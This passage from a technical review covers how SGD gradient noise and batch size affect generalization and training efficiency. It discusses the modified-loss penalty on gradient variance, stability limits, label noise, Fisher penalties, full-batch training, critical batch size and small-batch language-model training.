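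The same holds for any number of batches and weights. Smith and colleagues split the average squared batch gradient into the squared length of the mean gradient $G$ and the variance of the batch gradient. Averaging also over the ways of dividing the examples into batches, they obtain

$$\text{modified loss}=L+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}|G|^2+\frac{N-B}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{4B}\,\mathrm{tr}(C).$$

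The last term contains both the measured gradient variance $\mathrm{tr}(C)$ and the ratio $\varepsilon/B$ that sets the injected noise. The factor $(N-B)/(N-1)$ corrects for drawing batches without replacement. It is close to 1 when the batch is a small part of the training set. With the full batch it is zero, and only the penalty on the mean gradient remains.

### How the reversal arises

Suppose two solutions have the same training loss and mean gradients close to zero, but their gradient variances are 4 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a large training set, the penalties are as follows.

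| Batch size | Penalty at variance 4 | Penalty at variance 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0031 | 0.0008 | 0.0023 |
| 512 | 0.00020 | 0.00005 | 0.00015 |

Training with batches of 32 favors the low-variance solution even if its loss is 0.002 higher, but with batches of 512, the same difference in loss easily outweighs the penalty on variance. The extra noise from smaller batches therefore leads training to a solution with lower measured variance.

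Suppose a researcher compares finished networks without changing how they were trained. The networks trained with small batches have low variance and, as in the batch-size experiments, often do better on new data. Higher variance therefore goes with worse results, even though adding noise to training would have improved them. This fits Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, where higher final variance went with a larger generalization gap when batch size or learning rate varied. The argument applies less to settings such as width, which do not change $\varepsilon/B$.

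The formula also doesn't say that lower variance improves test performance. It explains how training selects low variance, and the benefit needs separate evidence.

### Limits of the small-step theory

The derivation describes the average path over all batch orders, not any single run. It assumes a constant learning rate, no momentum, a smooth loss and one use of each example per epoch. If per-example gradients are so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite, the last term has no meaning.

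The most restrictive assumption is that $\varepsilon N/B$ is small, since the derivation drops every term of third order in it. Smith and colleagues call this "an extreme approximation". In their main experiment, the best learning rate was 1/64 with batches of 32 from 50,000 images, so $\varepsilon N/B$ was about 24. Higher-order terms could therefore matter at the learning rates people use. The series behind the modified loss doesn't converge near the point where training becomes unstable.

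The penalty is also zero wherever every example has a zero gradient, so it doesn't favor any one solution that fits the training set perfectly over another. In classification, the squared gradients shrink faster than the loss as the network becomes confident, so the penalty should matter most before the network has finished fitting its data.

Despite these limits, the theory did well in Smith and colleagues' own tests. They trained a narrow Wide-ResNet without batch normalization on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs. With the ordinary loss, test accuracy was best at a learning rate of $2^{-6}$, 16 times the best rate for training accuracy. They then fixed the learning rate at $2^{-9}$, too small for the hidden penalty to have much effect, and added the penalty to the loss with an adjustable coefficient in place of $\varepsilon$. Test accuracy rose, and the best coefficient was again $2^{-6}$. With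 that coefficient, the same learning rate, $2^{-8}$, was best for both training and test accuracy. In a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, tuning the coefficient also had much the same effect as tuning the learning rate, but the best values differed by a factor of eight.

In the derivation, an epoch moves the weights to first order by $-\varepsilon$ times the sum of all the batch gradients, which is the same in every order, so the penalty doesn't come from random kicks that push the weights out of sharp valleys. In a second test, Smith and colleagues separated the penalty from the noise by modifying SGD to take $n$ small steps on each batch before going on to the next. If each small step has learning rate $\varepsilon/n$, the total movement and the usual measure of injected noise stay the same to first order, but the hidden penalty is $n$ times weaker. For a Wide-ResNet trained for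 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per batch to 88.8% with 16. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy depended on the learning rate of each small step and hardly at all on the sum of those rates over a batch. Both results contradict the view that $\varepsilon/B$ improves generalization just by setting the strength of random motion. They are also compatible with an explanation based on stability, since the CIFAR-10 network could not tolerate small steps as large as those of ordinary SGD.

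### Where noisy training cannot settle

The stability argument needs no small steps. Suppose that the loss on example $i$ is $\tfrac12h_iw^2$, so all examples have their minimum at $w=0$ but differ in curvature. A step on a batch with average curvature $h_B$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\varepsilon h_B$. Write $h$ for the mean of the curvatures and $s^2$ for their variance. The expected squared distance from the minimum is then multiplied at every step by

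$$(1-\varepsilon h)^2+\frac{N-B}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^2s^2}{B}.$$

If this exceeds 1, the weight moves away from the minimum. For a large training set, the condition for staying there simplifies to

$$h+\frac{s^2}{Bh}\le\frac{2}{\varepsilon}.$$

At a learning rate of 0.1, the right-hand side is 20. Suppose one example in five has a curvature of 50 and the others have zero curvature, so that $h=10$ and $s^2=400$. The left-hand side is then 10 for the full batch, 11.25 for batches of 32, exactly 20 for batches of four, and 50 for single examples. Full-batch training can therefore stay at this minimum, but training on single examples can't, even though the model fits every example perfectly there. Raising the learning rate can also prevent training from staying at the minimum, because it lowers the right-hand side.

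Near the minimum, example $i$ has gradient $h_iw$, so the gradient variance is $s^2w^2$. The minima where small-batch training is unstable are therefore those around which the gradient variance rises steeply. Jastrzębski and colleagues based their prediction of lower variance on this stability condition, which they took from a 2018 paper by Wu, Ma and E. They assumed that curvature grows during training until training is about to become unstable, and that the direction of greatest curvature is also the direction of greatest gradient variance. In their experiments, curvature and gradient variance both peaked early, at around 60% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they expect the learning rate and batch size at the start of training to affect the rest of it.

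Work on the "edge of stability" addresses how training reaches flatter minima. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that in full-batch training the largest curvature rises to about $2/\varepsilon$ and then hovers there while the loss keeps falling. In SGD it levels off at a lower value, which is lower still for smaller batches. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024), Andreyev and Beneventano found that another quantity, which they call batch sharpness, does settle at $2/\varepsilon$ in SGD. Batch sharpness is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches with more weight on larger gradients. They observed this on CIFAR-10 and house-number images with various batch sizes, learning rates and architectures. In a June 2025 revision, they also proved that oscillations become unstable when batch sharpness exceeds $2/\varepsilon$.

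Andreyev and Beneventano distinguish two kinds of oscillation. The first is jitter in the weights, which occurs in any valley, however flat, because batch gradients differ. Raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size only widens this jitter. The second kind occurs once batch sharpness has reached $2/\varepsilon$, when the same change threw the weights out of the valley and made the loss spike. Noise-driven jitter was present during most of training, but on its own it did not stop curvature from rising. They conclude that models that simply add noise to gradient descent can misrepresent SGD.

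Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derived how far below $2/\varepsilon$ the largest curvature should settle. Ordinary descent raises the curvature at a rate $\alpha$. Swings of size $x$ along the steepest direction lower it at a rate $\beta x^2/2$, where $\beta$ depends on how quickly curvature changes as the weights move. The two balance when the average of $x^2$ is $2\alpha/\beta$. Gradient noise with variance $\sigma^2$ along this direction makes the swings larger at every step. They can only stay the same size on average if the rest of the dynamics shrinks them, and that requires a curvature below $2/\varepsilon$. Solving for the balance gives

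$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon}-\text{largest curvature}\approx\frac{\varepsilon\beta\sigma^2}{4\alpha}.$$

Since $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a batch gradient, doubling the batch size halves the difference if nothing else changes. At a learning rate of 0.1, a network whose largest curvature is 12 at batch size 32 would have a largest curvature of 16 at batch size 64. Liao and colleagues report quantitative agreement with the formula in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10. Their proof assumes that the noise is weak and that one direction is clearly steeper than all others, and it covers a limited number of steps. Because the formula describes curvature, it implies lower gradient variance only if variance falls along with curvature, as Jastrzębski and colleagues assumed.

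### Noise in the labels

The theory is most complete for label noise, which the experimenter adds on purpose. Each label shifts up or down by a random amount of size $\sigma$ whenever the network uses it. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that, with squared loss and training error near zero, this noise acts like a penalty on the squared gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, summed over the examples. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee) proved a version of this result for longer stretches of training and larger learning rates.

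To see how it works, take a valley with loss $\tfrac12h(z)x^2$, where $x$ runs across the valley and $z$ along its floor. At $x=0$ the loss is zero for every $z$, so noiseless training would stay wherever it arrived. Label noise keeps $x$ jittering with a variance of about $\varepsilon\sigma^2/(2B)$. The jitter raises the average loss more where the valley is narrow, so the weights drift along the floor towards lower $h$. For small learning rates this is equivalent to adding the penalty

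$$\frac{\varepsilon\sigma^2}{4B}\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the network fits the original labels perfectly, the gradient variance under label noise is exactly $\sigma^2\mathrm{tr}(H)$. The penalty is therefore $\varepsilon/(4B)$ times the gradient variance, the same expression as in Smith and colleagues' modified loss, although the two derivations make different assumptions.

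For larger learning rates, Damian and colleagues replace each curvature $h$ in the trace by $-\tfrac{2}{\varepsilon}\ln(1-\varepsilon h/2)$, which grows without limit as $h$ approaches the stability limit, $2/\varepsilon$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the exact penalty is 39% larger than the small-step formula gives for a curvature of 10, and about three times as large for a curvature of 19.

The theorem guarantees only that training comes close to a point where the gradient of the penalized loss is zero, which may not be its lowest point. It also requires training to start near a perfect fit and the learning rate to stay clearly below the stability limit. Damian and colleagues tested the theorem by starting from weights that fit all training data but generalized poorly. Ordinary SGD can't leave such a point, because the gradient of every example is zero there. With label noise, training moved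 to flatter solutions that performed better on test data.

### Penalizing the Fisher trace

In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2021) asked whether high gradient variance early in training causes the poor generalization of networks trained with small learning rates. They measured a related quantity, the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which is the average squared length of the per-example gradient when each input's label is drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. For every input, these gradients average to zero over the drawn labels, so the trace is exactly the per-example gradient variance that the network would have if its predictions were the true label probabilities.

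With real labels, the Fisher trace and the measured gradient variance can differ a lot. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. With the correct label, the squared error that enters the gradient is 0.01. With labels drawn from the network's predictions, it is 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 otherwise, which averages 0.09. The two quantities would be equal if a tenth of the real labels disagreed with the prediction. In a network that has memorized its training labels, the Fisher trace is usually much larger than the measured gradient variance.

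Among networks trained with different learning rates on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, those with a higher Fisher trace within the first two to seven epochs tended to have lower final test accuracy. The same was true across batch sizes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, early gradient variance predicted generalization poorly overall, but it correlated with the generalization gap when only the learning rate changed.

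Jastrzębski and colleagues then penalized the trace directly. They trained with learning rates 10 to 30 times smaller than the best one, which led to overfitting, and added either a Fisher penalty or a penalty on the ordinary batch gradient. The table shows results for two of the networks, trained without data augmentation.

| Network and measure | Best learning rate | Small rate | Small rate, gradient penalty | Small rate, Fisher penalty |
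|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, test accuracy (%) | 45.9 | 36.9 | 47.4 | 49.9 |
| VGG-11, peak Fisher trace | 51 | 148 | 59 | 65 |
| Simple convolutional on CIFAR-10, test accuracy (%) | 76.9 | 71.3 | 75.7 | 79.7 |
| Simple convolutional, peak Fisher trace | 24 | 52 | 25 | 20 |

Both penalties reduced the peak of the Fisher trace and recovered most or all of the lost accuracy. Starting the Fisher penalty late left the accuracy significantly lower. In a separate experiment, the group trained one ResNet with strong regularization and another with weak regularization for 20 epochs, then continued each in eight runs with weak regularization. The runs that began with a low Fisher trace were more likely to end in flat minima.

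However, the height of the peak does not fully explain accuracy. In VGG-11, the gradient penalty produced a lower peak than the Fisher penalty but also lower accuracy. A DenseNet on CIFAR-100 reached 66.4% accuracy with the Fisher penalty and 66.1% with the best learning rate and no penalty, even though its peak trace was 66 with the penalty and only 25 without it.

A more specific explanation involves memorization. When a quarter of the CIFAR-100 labels were random, the Fisher penalty, which penalizes large gradients, raised VGG-11's test accuracy from 41.7% to 60.2%. Mislabelled images had larger gradients than correctly labelled ones, and the penalty slowed learning on them more. In that case the penalty works because it delays the fitting of wrong labels, and low variance is a sign that the network hasn't fitted them yet.

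### Penalties in large-batch training

If large batches generalize worse because the hidden penalty is too weak, adding it back should restore their accuracy. Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, tested this with batches of 5,120 divided into micro-batches of 128. They penalized the average squared length of the micro-batch gradients. Its expected value is $|G|^2+\mathrm{tr}(C)/128$, so the penalty has the same two terms as the implicit penalty of SGD with batches of 128. They tuned the learning rate and the penalty strength separately for each method. The table gives the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 in percent.

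| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 128 | 92.3 | 71.0 | 39.6 | 93.7 |
| Batch 5,120 | 90.0 | 66.5 | 27.7 | 90.4 |
| Plus gradient penalty | 92.0 | 70.2 | 37.8 | 92.8 |
| Plus Fisher penalty | 91.8 | 71.2 | 40.3 | 93.7 |
| Plus Jacobian penalty, equal weights | 90.4 | 66.0 | 22.9 | 91.8 |
| Plus Jacobian penalty, random weights | 90.5 | 66.4 | 26.1 | 92.1 |

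The gradient penalty recovered between 72% and 85% of the lost accuracy. The Fisher penalty recovered all of it except on CIFAR-10.

The theory also predicts that the penalty's coefficient should be $\varepsilon/4$. At the learning rates Novack and colleagues used for small-batch training, this is 0.025 for the ResNet-18 and about 0.04 for a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10. The coefficient that worked best was 0.01 for the ResNet-18, which is reasonably close to the prediction, and 0.5 for the VGG-11, which is about 13 times the predicted value.

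When the micro-batches grew from 128 to 2,560 images, accuracy with the gradient penalty fell from 70.2% to 64.2% on CIFAR-100, below that of large-batch training without any penalty. On Tiny-ImageNet it fell from 37.8% to 32.0%, which is still better than no penalty. Larger micro-batches make the variance part of the penalty 20 times smaller relative to the part for the mean gradient, and a larger coefficient would not correct this because it strengthens both parts equally. A penalty on the mean gradient alone would not depend on the size of the micro-batches, so these drops in accuracy are the best evidence in these experiments that the variance term is what helps.

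The Jacobian penalties failed nearly everywhere, though they recovered about half of the loss on SVHN. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. A loss gradient is the Jacobian multiplied by the prediction errors, and the Jacobian penalties replaced those errors with equal or random coefficients. The result suggests that the strength of the penalty on badly fitted examples matters. It also casts doubt on applying the label-noise theory for squared loss to classification, because the implicit penalty in that theory is on the size of the output derivatives, regardless of errors. The Jacobian penalties don't exactly match that implicit penalty, since Novack and colleagues averaged the derivatives over a micro-batch before squaring them.

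Matching the gradients of small-batch training was not always necessary for good accuracy, either. Grafting takes each step's direction from the large batch and its length from the gradient of one micro-batch. On CIFAR-10 it reached 92.2% accuracy, nearly the small-batch result, although the gradient lengths during training did not resemble those of small-batch SGD. On CIFAR-100, grafting reached only 68.4% and Orvieto and colleagues' anticorrelated noise 67.5%, compared with 71.2% for small batches. Novack and colleagues warn that many conclusions about SGD rest on CIFAR-10 alone.

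### Full-batch training

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using the whole training set in every step, then added changes one after another. All the full-batch runs in the table except the first use 3,000 steps.

| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
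| Full batch, settings of SGD | 300 | 75.42 |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| Plus gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| Plus gradient penalty on blocks of 128 images, doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| Same with blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68 |

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, which keeps full-batch training stable. Longer training and clipping closed about 18 of the 20 points between the plain full-batch run and SGD, while the penalty and the higher learning rate together closed fewer than two. The higher rate helped only with the penalty. Most of the difference was therefore an optimization problem. After clipping, the training loss was similar to SGD's, and the penalty closed the remaining gap on new data.

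Random crops and flips of the images still added some noise to these runs. To remove it, Geiping and colleagues made a fixed training set with ten altered copies of each image. Full-batch training with the penalty then reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same data. Without altered copies, it reached 89.17%, slightly below the 90.07% of carefully tuned SGD. Random sampling is therefore not necessary for good generalization on CIFAR-10, at least for networks of this type.

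At peak learning rates, the explicit penalty on gradient variance was 32 times stronger than SGD's implicit one, though it was applied over far fewer steps. Its coefficient was $0.8/(4\times32)$, or about 0.006, with a peak rate of 0.8 and blocks of 32 images. For the SGD run, with a peak rate of 0.1 and batches of 128, the modified loss gives a coefficient of about 0.0002. It is therefore unclear whether a penalty at SGD's own strength would have been enough.

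### Whether low variance is the cause

In several settings a penalty can replace noise, but that alone doesn't show that noise helps by lowering gradient variance. If the penalty and the noise work in the same way, adding the penalty to training that already has the right amount of noise should change little. Geiping and colleagues found that adding it to SGD raised accuracy from 95.70% to 95.81%, which is within the variation between runs. Jastrzębski and colleagues found larger gains in some networks. Even with the best learning rate and data augmentation, the Fisher penalty raised the accuracy of VGG-11 on CIFAR-100 from 59.8% to 65.1%, and that of a Wide-ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet from 54.7% to 60.0%. In those networks the penalty acted as an additional regularizer, so its success doesn't show what the noise had been doing.

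Sharpness is an even harder confounder to rule out. Near a good fit, the curvature matrix is approximately the average of $g_ig_i^{\top}$ over the examples. The trace of this average is the gradient variance plus the squared norm of the mean gradient, so a penalty that lowers either sharpness or gradient variance will normally lower both. Geiping and colleagues found that clipping and the penalty were associated with flatter solutions. The stability argument also limits both quantities at once, so neither the theory nor these experiments can show which one matters for performance on new data.

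The modified loss contains gradients computed with the real labels, yet a penalty on those gradients mostly did worse than the Fisher penalty, which uses labels drawn from the network's predictions. In Jastrzębski and colleagues' experiments, even a penalty using labels drawn uniformly at random worked about as well as the Fisher penalty. If low measured variance were what improves generalization, penalizing it directly should work best.

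A more decisive experiment would penalize $\mathrm{tr}(C)$ without the mean gradient and compare networks with equal sharpness and equal training loss. It would also need other kinds of data, because all the penalty experiments here trained image classifiers, mostly on small images and for many epochs. Training for many epochs repeats the same wrong labels, so there is much more memorization for a penalty to prevent than in one-pass training.

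## Batch size and gradient noise in large language models

Language-model pretraining usually uses each piece of text about once, so there is almost no generalization gap for injected noise to shrink. In most experiments, the noise changes only how many steps and how much text a model needs to reach a given loss. The relative noise in the gradient rises as a language model improves, so a high gradient noise scale often accompanies a better model. Most of this evidence comes from models with at most about a billion weights, far fewer than the leading models have.

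### Training on examples seen once

When every batch consists of new examples from the same source as the test data, the batch loss computed before each step is an unbiased estimate of the test loss, because the model has never seen those examples. The batch gradient is likewise an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss, the average over everything the source could produce. Training therefore lowers the same function that the test loss estimates. With a fixed training set, training lowers the loss on that set, which can keep falling after the test loss has stopped.

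The hidden penalty on gradient variance also disappears, at least at the order of approximation in Smith and colleagues' derivation. Take the earlier example of one weight and two batches, with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ and curvatures $h_1$ and $h_2$, but let both batches be fresh. The first step again changes the second gradient by $-\varepsilon h_2g_1$. Since the batches are independent, the average of $h_2g_1$ is $HG$, where $H$ and $G$ are the mean curvature and gradient, and the two steps move the weight on average by

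$$-2\varepsilon G+\varepsilon^2HG.$$

Two noiseless steps on the expected loss would move it by the same amount. The variance penalty came from the terms $h_1g_1$ and $h_2g_2$, which describe how a batch affects its own later gradient, and these terms do not arise when training uses each batch only once.

Gradient noise could still affect one-pass training in other ways. The stability argument, for instance, applies even when no example is repeated, because small batches can push the weights out of a valley where curvature varies greatly between examples. Some regularizers can also help when there is no generalization gap. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues found in *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023) that weight decay can lower the loss in one-pass training. Experiments are needed to determine whether noise can too.

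### Switching the batch size during a run

Vyas and colleagues compared batch sizes in one-pass training and in training that repeats the data. They trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on the web-text collection C4. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images, and a newer convolutional network on ImageNet. For ImageNet, they approximated one-pass training with ten epochs on altered copies of the images. In all three settings, larger batches gave a lower test loss after the same number of steps of one-pass training.

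That result alone is weak evidence against a benefit of noise. After the same number of steps, a run with batches of 512 has used eight times as much data as one with batches of 64. Even if noise helped somewhat, the extra data could help more.

The switching experiments are more informative. Vyas and colleagues used them to test whether noisy and quiet runs head towards different solutions (the "fork in the road") or noisy runs follow the route of noiseless gradient descent with some random scatter around it (the "golden path"). They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 for 2,880 steps, then raised the batch size to 512 and left the learning rate unchanged. The loss dropped sharply and then followed almost exactly the curve of a model trained with 512 throughout, shifted to later steps. The noisy phase had slowed training but had not led the model to a worse or better solution. In the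 reverse experiment, the loss rose at once when the batch size was cut from 512 to 64 after 960 steps, then followed a shifted copy of the small-batch curve.

Two models with the same loss can still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues measured the distance between the models' predicted probabilities on test data, as half the sum of the absolute differences. After the switch to large batches, the distance between the formerly noisy model and a low-noise model of equal loss was about the same as the distance between two low-noise models with different random seeds. This held for both C4 and CIFAR-5m.

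A quadratic loss shows why the loss could drop so suddenly. Let the loss be $\tfrac12hw^2$, and let each batch gradient be $hw$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The average weight shrinks by the factor $1-\varepsilon h$ at every step, exactly as it would without noise. The noise only scatters the weight around this average. For small learning rates, the scatter settles at a variance of about $\varepsilon\sigma^2/(2h)$ and raises the average loss by

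$$\frac{h}{2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\sigma^2}{2h}=\frac{\varepsilon\sigma^2}{4}.$$

Making the batch eight times larger cuts $\sigma^2$, and therefore the excess loss, by a factor of eight. In steep directions, this drop in loss takes only a few steps.

Vyas and colleagues proved the quadratic case for any number of weights, but they assumed that the noise is equally strong everywhere. That assumption rules out a preference for low-variance regions, so the theorem can't show that real networks have none. They also acknowledge that the golden path fails in some simple non-convex examples. The experiments with GPT-2-small used a constant learning rate and lasted a few thousand steps, far fewer than a normal pretraining run.

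### Critical batch size

If noise is mainly a cost, the practical question is how much to pay to reduce it. In 2018, before today's large language models, McCandlish and colleagues answered it by calculating the expected loss after one step:

$$L-\varepsilon|G|^2+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\left(G^{\top}HG+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(HC)}{B}\right).$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and $C$ the per-example gradient covariance. Noise appears only in the last term, which raises the loss wherever the noise lies in upward-curving directions. With the best learning rate for each batch size, the improvement from one step is

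$$\frac{\text{largest possible improvement}}{1+\mathcal{B}/B},\qquad \mathcal{B}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(HC)}{G^{\top}HG}.$$

If the loss curves equally in every direction, $H$ cancels and $\mathcal{B}$ becomes the gradient noise scale. At a noise scale of 1,000, batches of 100 achieve 9% of the largest possible improvement, batches of 1,000 achieve 50%, and batches of 10,000 achieve 91%.

Over a whole run, the theory gives a trade-off between the number of steps $S$ and the number of examples $E$ needed to reach a given loss:

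$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}}-1\right)=1.$$

The critical batch size is $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$, at which training takes twice the minimum of both. For an invented task that needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 million examples, it is 1,000:

| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

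Shrinking a batch that is already well below the critical size saves almost no data, and enlarging one that is already well above it saves almost no training steps. McCandlish and colleagues found that the gradient noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, on tasks where the critical size ranged from about 20 images to millions of observations in a computer game.

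The calculation covers only the next step. McCandlish and colleagues point out that greedy choices can be poor in the long run, for example because of bad local minima, and that the critical batch size would be smaller if noise helped training avoid them. The golden-path experiments suggest that this correction is small in one-pass training.

### Why better language models have noisier gradients

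As training approaches a minimum, the mean gradient shrinks, but the variance of the gradient across examples need not. Suppose a model with one weight $w$ predicts $y$ as $wx$, where $x$ is 1 or −1 and $y=w^*x$ plus a random error with variance 1. With the loss $\tfrac12(y-wx)^2$, the mean gradient is $w-w^*$, and the variance across examples is 1 for any $w$.

| Distance from the best weight | Expected loss | Gradient variance | Gradient noise scale |
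|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.545 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.505 | 1 | 100 |

The noise scale rises a hundredfold while the model improves and the measured gradient variance stays the same. Something similar probably happens in language modelling, because nobody can predict the next word with certainty. Even an excellent model makes errors on new text, and those errors keep its per-example gradients from vanishing. But the gradient variance of an image classifier that has memorized its training set can fall to nearly zero.

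McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale of an ImageNet classifier ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 during the main phase of training and rose into the hundreds of thousands and even millions near the end. Recurrent language models of different sizes had about the same noise scale at equal loss. The larger models ended with higher noise scales only because they reached lower losses.

In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer kinds of model. They released measurements from 433 training runs, 178 of them with GPT-style language models of 22 million to 1 billion weights, each trained on 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. At equal training loss, the noise scale was again roughly the same for all model sizes. It reached about a million tokens in the language models, tens of thousands of images in the classifiers, and only hundreds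 in the image generators.

A badly chosen learning rate can also cause a high noise scale. With the same model and batch size, changing the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 changed the noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. As in the earlier test by McCandlish and colleagues, a learning rate too low for the batch size raises the noise scale without improving the model. Well-tuned runs with similar final losses had similar noise scales throughout training, even when their batch sizes differed by a factor of 16. Aach and colleagues therefore treat the noise scale as a kind of temperature of training.

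Their data are nearly sufficient for a correlation study of language models. They recorded the gradient variance and the squared length of the mean gradient separately, along with the loss on held-out text. They plot the noise scale against the loss, but report no correlation between the variance and test performance across models. They also state that the noise scale gives no direct information about generalization. Someone could rank the 178 language-model runs by variance and by held-out loss, within groups that share the same model size and batch size. Differences in learning rate would still be a confounder, and most settings have only one random seed. The test would also cover only models far smaller than today's leading ones.

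### Measuring the critical batch size directly

The noise scale is a shortcut for estimating the critical batch size, but it assumes that training uses plain SGD and that the loss curves equally in all directions. Neither assumption holds for language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) instead measured the critical batch size by starting new branches of training from saved checkpoints. When they multiplied a branch's batch size by $k$, they multiplied its learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$, a common rule for Adam. After 2 billion tokens, they took the critical batch size to be the largest one whose loss was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller one.

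The method was applied to two OLMo models, which are open language models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. In both, the critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then leveled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The gradient noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and in the larger model it didn't follow the same trend.

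The disagreement comes partly from different definitions of the critical batch size. Aach and colleagues defined it as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more data to reach the same loss. The noise scale underestimated this value for language models, though by much less than Merrill and colleagues found, and overestimated it for CIFAR-10 classifiers. Merrill and colleagues required only that the loss recover within a fixed amount of text, which allows larger batches. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) described the noise scale as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimator.

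Because the critical batch size rises during training, Merrill and colleagues tried starting with small batches and enlarging them later, which they call batch-size warmup. They trained the 1-billion-weight model on 608 billion tokens, starting with batches of 1,024 documents and doubling the size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. They compared this run with two others that used constant batch sizes. In all three runs, they then trained the model on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero, a stage called "mid-training".

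| Batch size | Steps saved | Loss after pretraining | Loss after mid-training | Loss on task answers after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | – | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| 1,024 rising to 4,096 | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

The last column is the loss on correct answers to question-answering tasks, in bits per byte. Warmup gave the lowest training loss and took far fewer steps than the small-batch run. The small-batch run had the highest loss before mid-training, but its loss fell by 0.057 as the learning rate decayed, compared with 0.046 for the other two runs. This fits the golden path hypothesis, in which noise adds excess loss that disappears when the noise is removed.

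On the task answers, the small batch did best even though its training loss was slightly higher than the warmup run's. This could be because noise has a benefit that the training loss doesn't capture. But each schedule was run only once, and the differences are small. The training losses of the warmup and small-batch runs differ by 0.0053, which is less than the 0.01 tolerance that Merrill and colleagues chose arbitrarily to define the critical batch size.

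Other language-model experiments confirm that batch size matters little below the critical range. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best loss after 10.4 billion tokens varied by at most 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens, with the learning rate tuned for each size. At 2 million tokens, the difference was within 0.004. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) compared batch-size schedules for a Qwen3 model trained on 500 billion tokens. Raising the batch size from 2 million to 6 million tokens during training gave a lower training loss and better task results than a constant 4 million. Raising the learning rate at the same time brought no further improvement, perhaps because it restored some of the noise that the larger batches had removed.

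### Language models trained with very small batches

Merrill and colleagues' "small" batch contained about 4 million tokens. In 2025, two other groups trained language models with batches hundreds or thousands of times smaller and found that the smaller batches worked well, even with SGD instead of Adam. Researchers had widely considered SGD unsuitable for language models.

Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, went down to one sequence per batch. They attribute the poor reputation of small batches largely to a setting of Adam. To rescale its steps, Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, in which the weight of old gradients shrinks by a factor $\beta_2$ at each step. With the common value of 0.95, a gradient's weight halves in about 13.5 steps. That is about 6,900 sequences with batches of 512, but only 13.5 sequences with batches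 of one, which is too few for a stable average. Marek and colleagues keep this half-life constant in tokens by using

$$\beta_2^{\text{new}}=\beta_2^{\,B_{\text{new}}/B},$$

which gives 0.9999 for single sequences. With this rule, small batches matched larger ones in a setting where earlier work had found them worse.

In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) compared Adam to SGD with momentum. The table gives the main results of both groups. Adafactor is a variant of Adam that needs less memory.

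| Study | Weights | Sequences per small batch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marek and colleagues | 30 million | 1 | All four optimizers reached their lowest loss at this batch size |
| Marek and colleagues | 124 million | 1 | Adam and Adafactor matched Adam with batches of 512; plain SGD was slightly worse |
| Marek and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 1 | Plain SGD matched Adam with batches of 512; Adam and Adafactor did better |
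| Srećković and colleagues | 160 million | 64 | SGD with momentum came close to Adam |
| Srećković and colleagues | 410 million | 8 | SGD with momentum did better than Adam |
| Srećković and colleagues | 1 billion | 16 | SGD with momentum did better than Adam |

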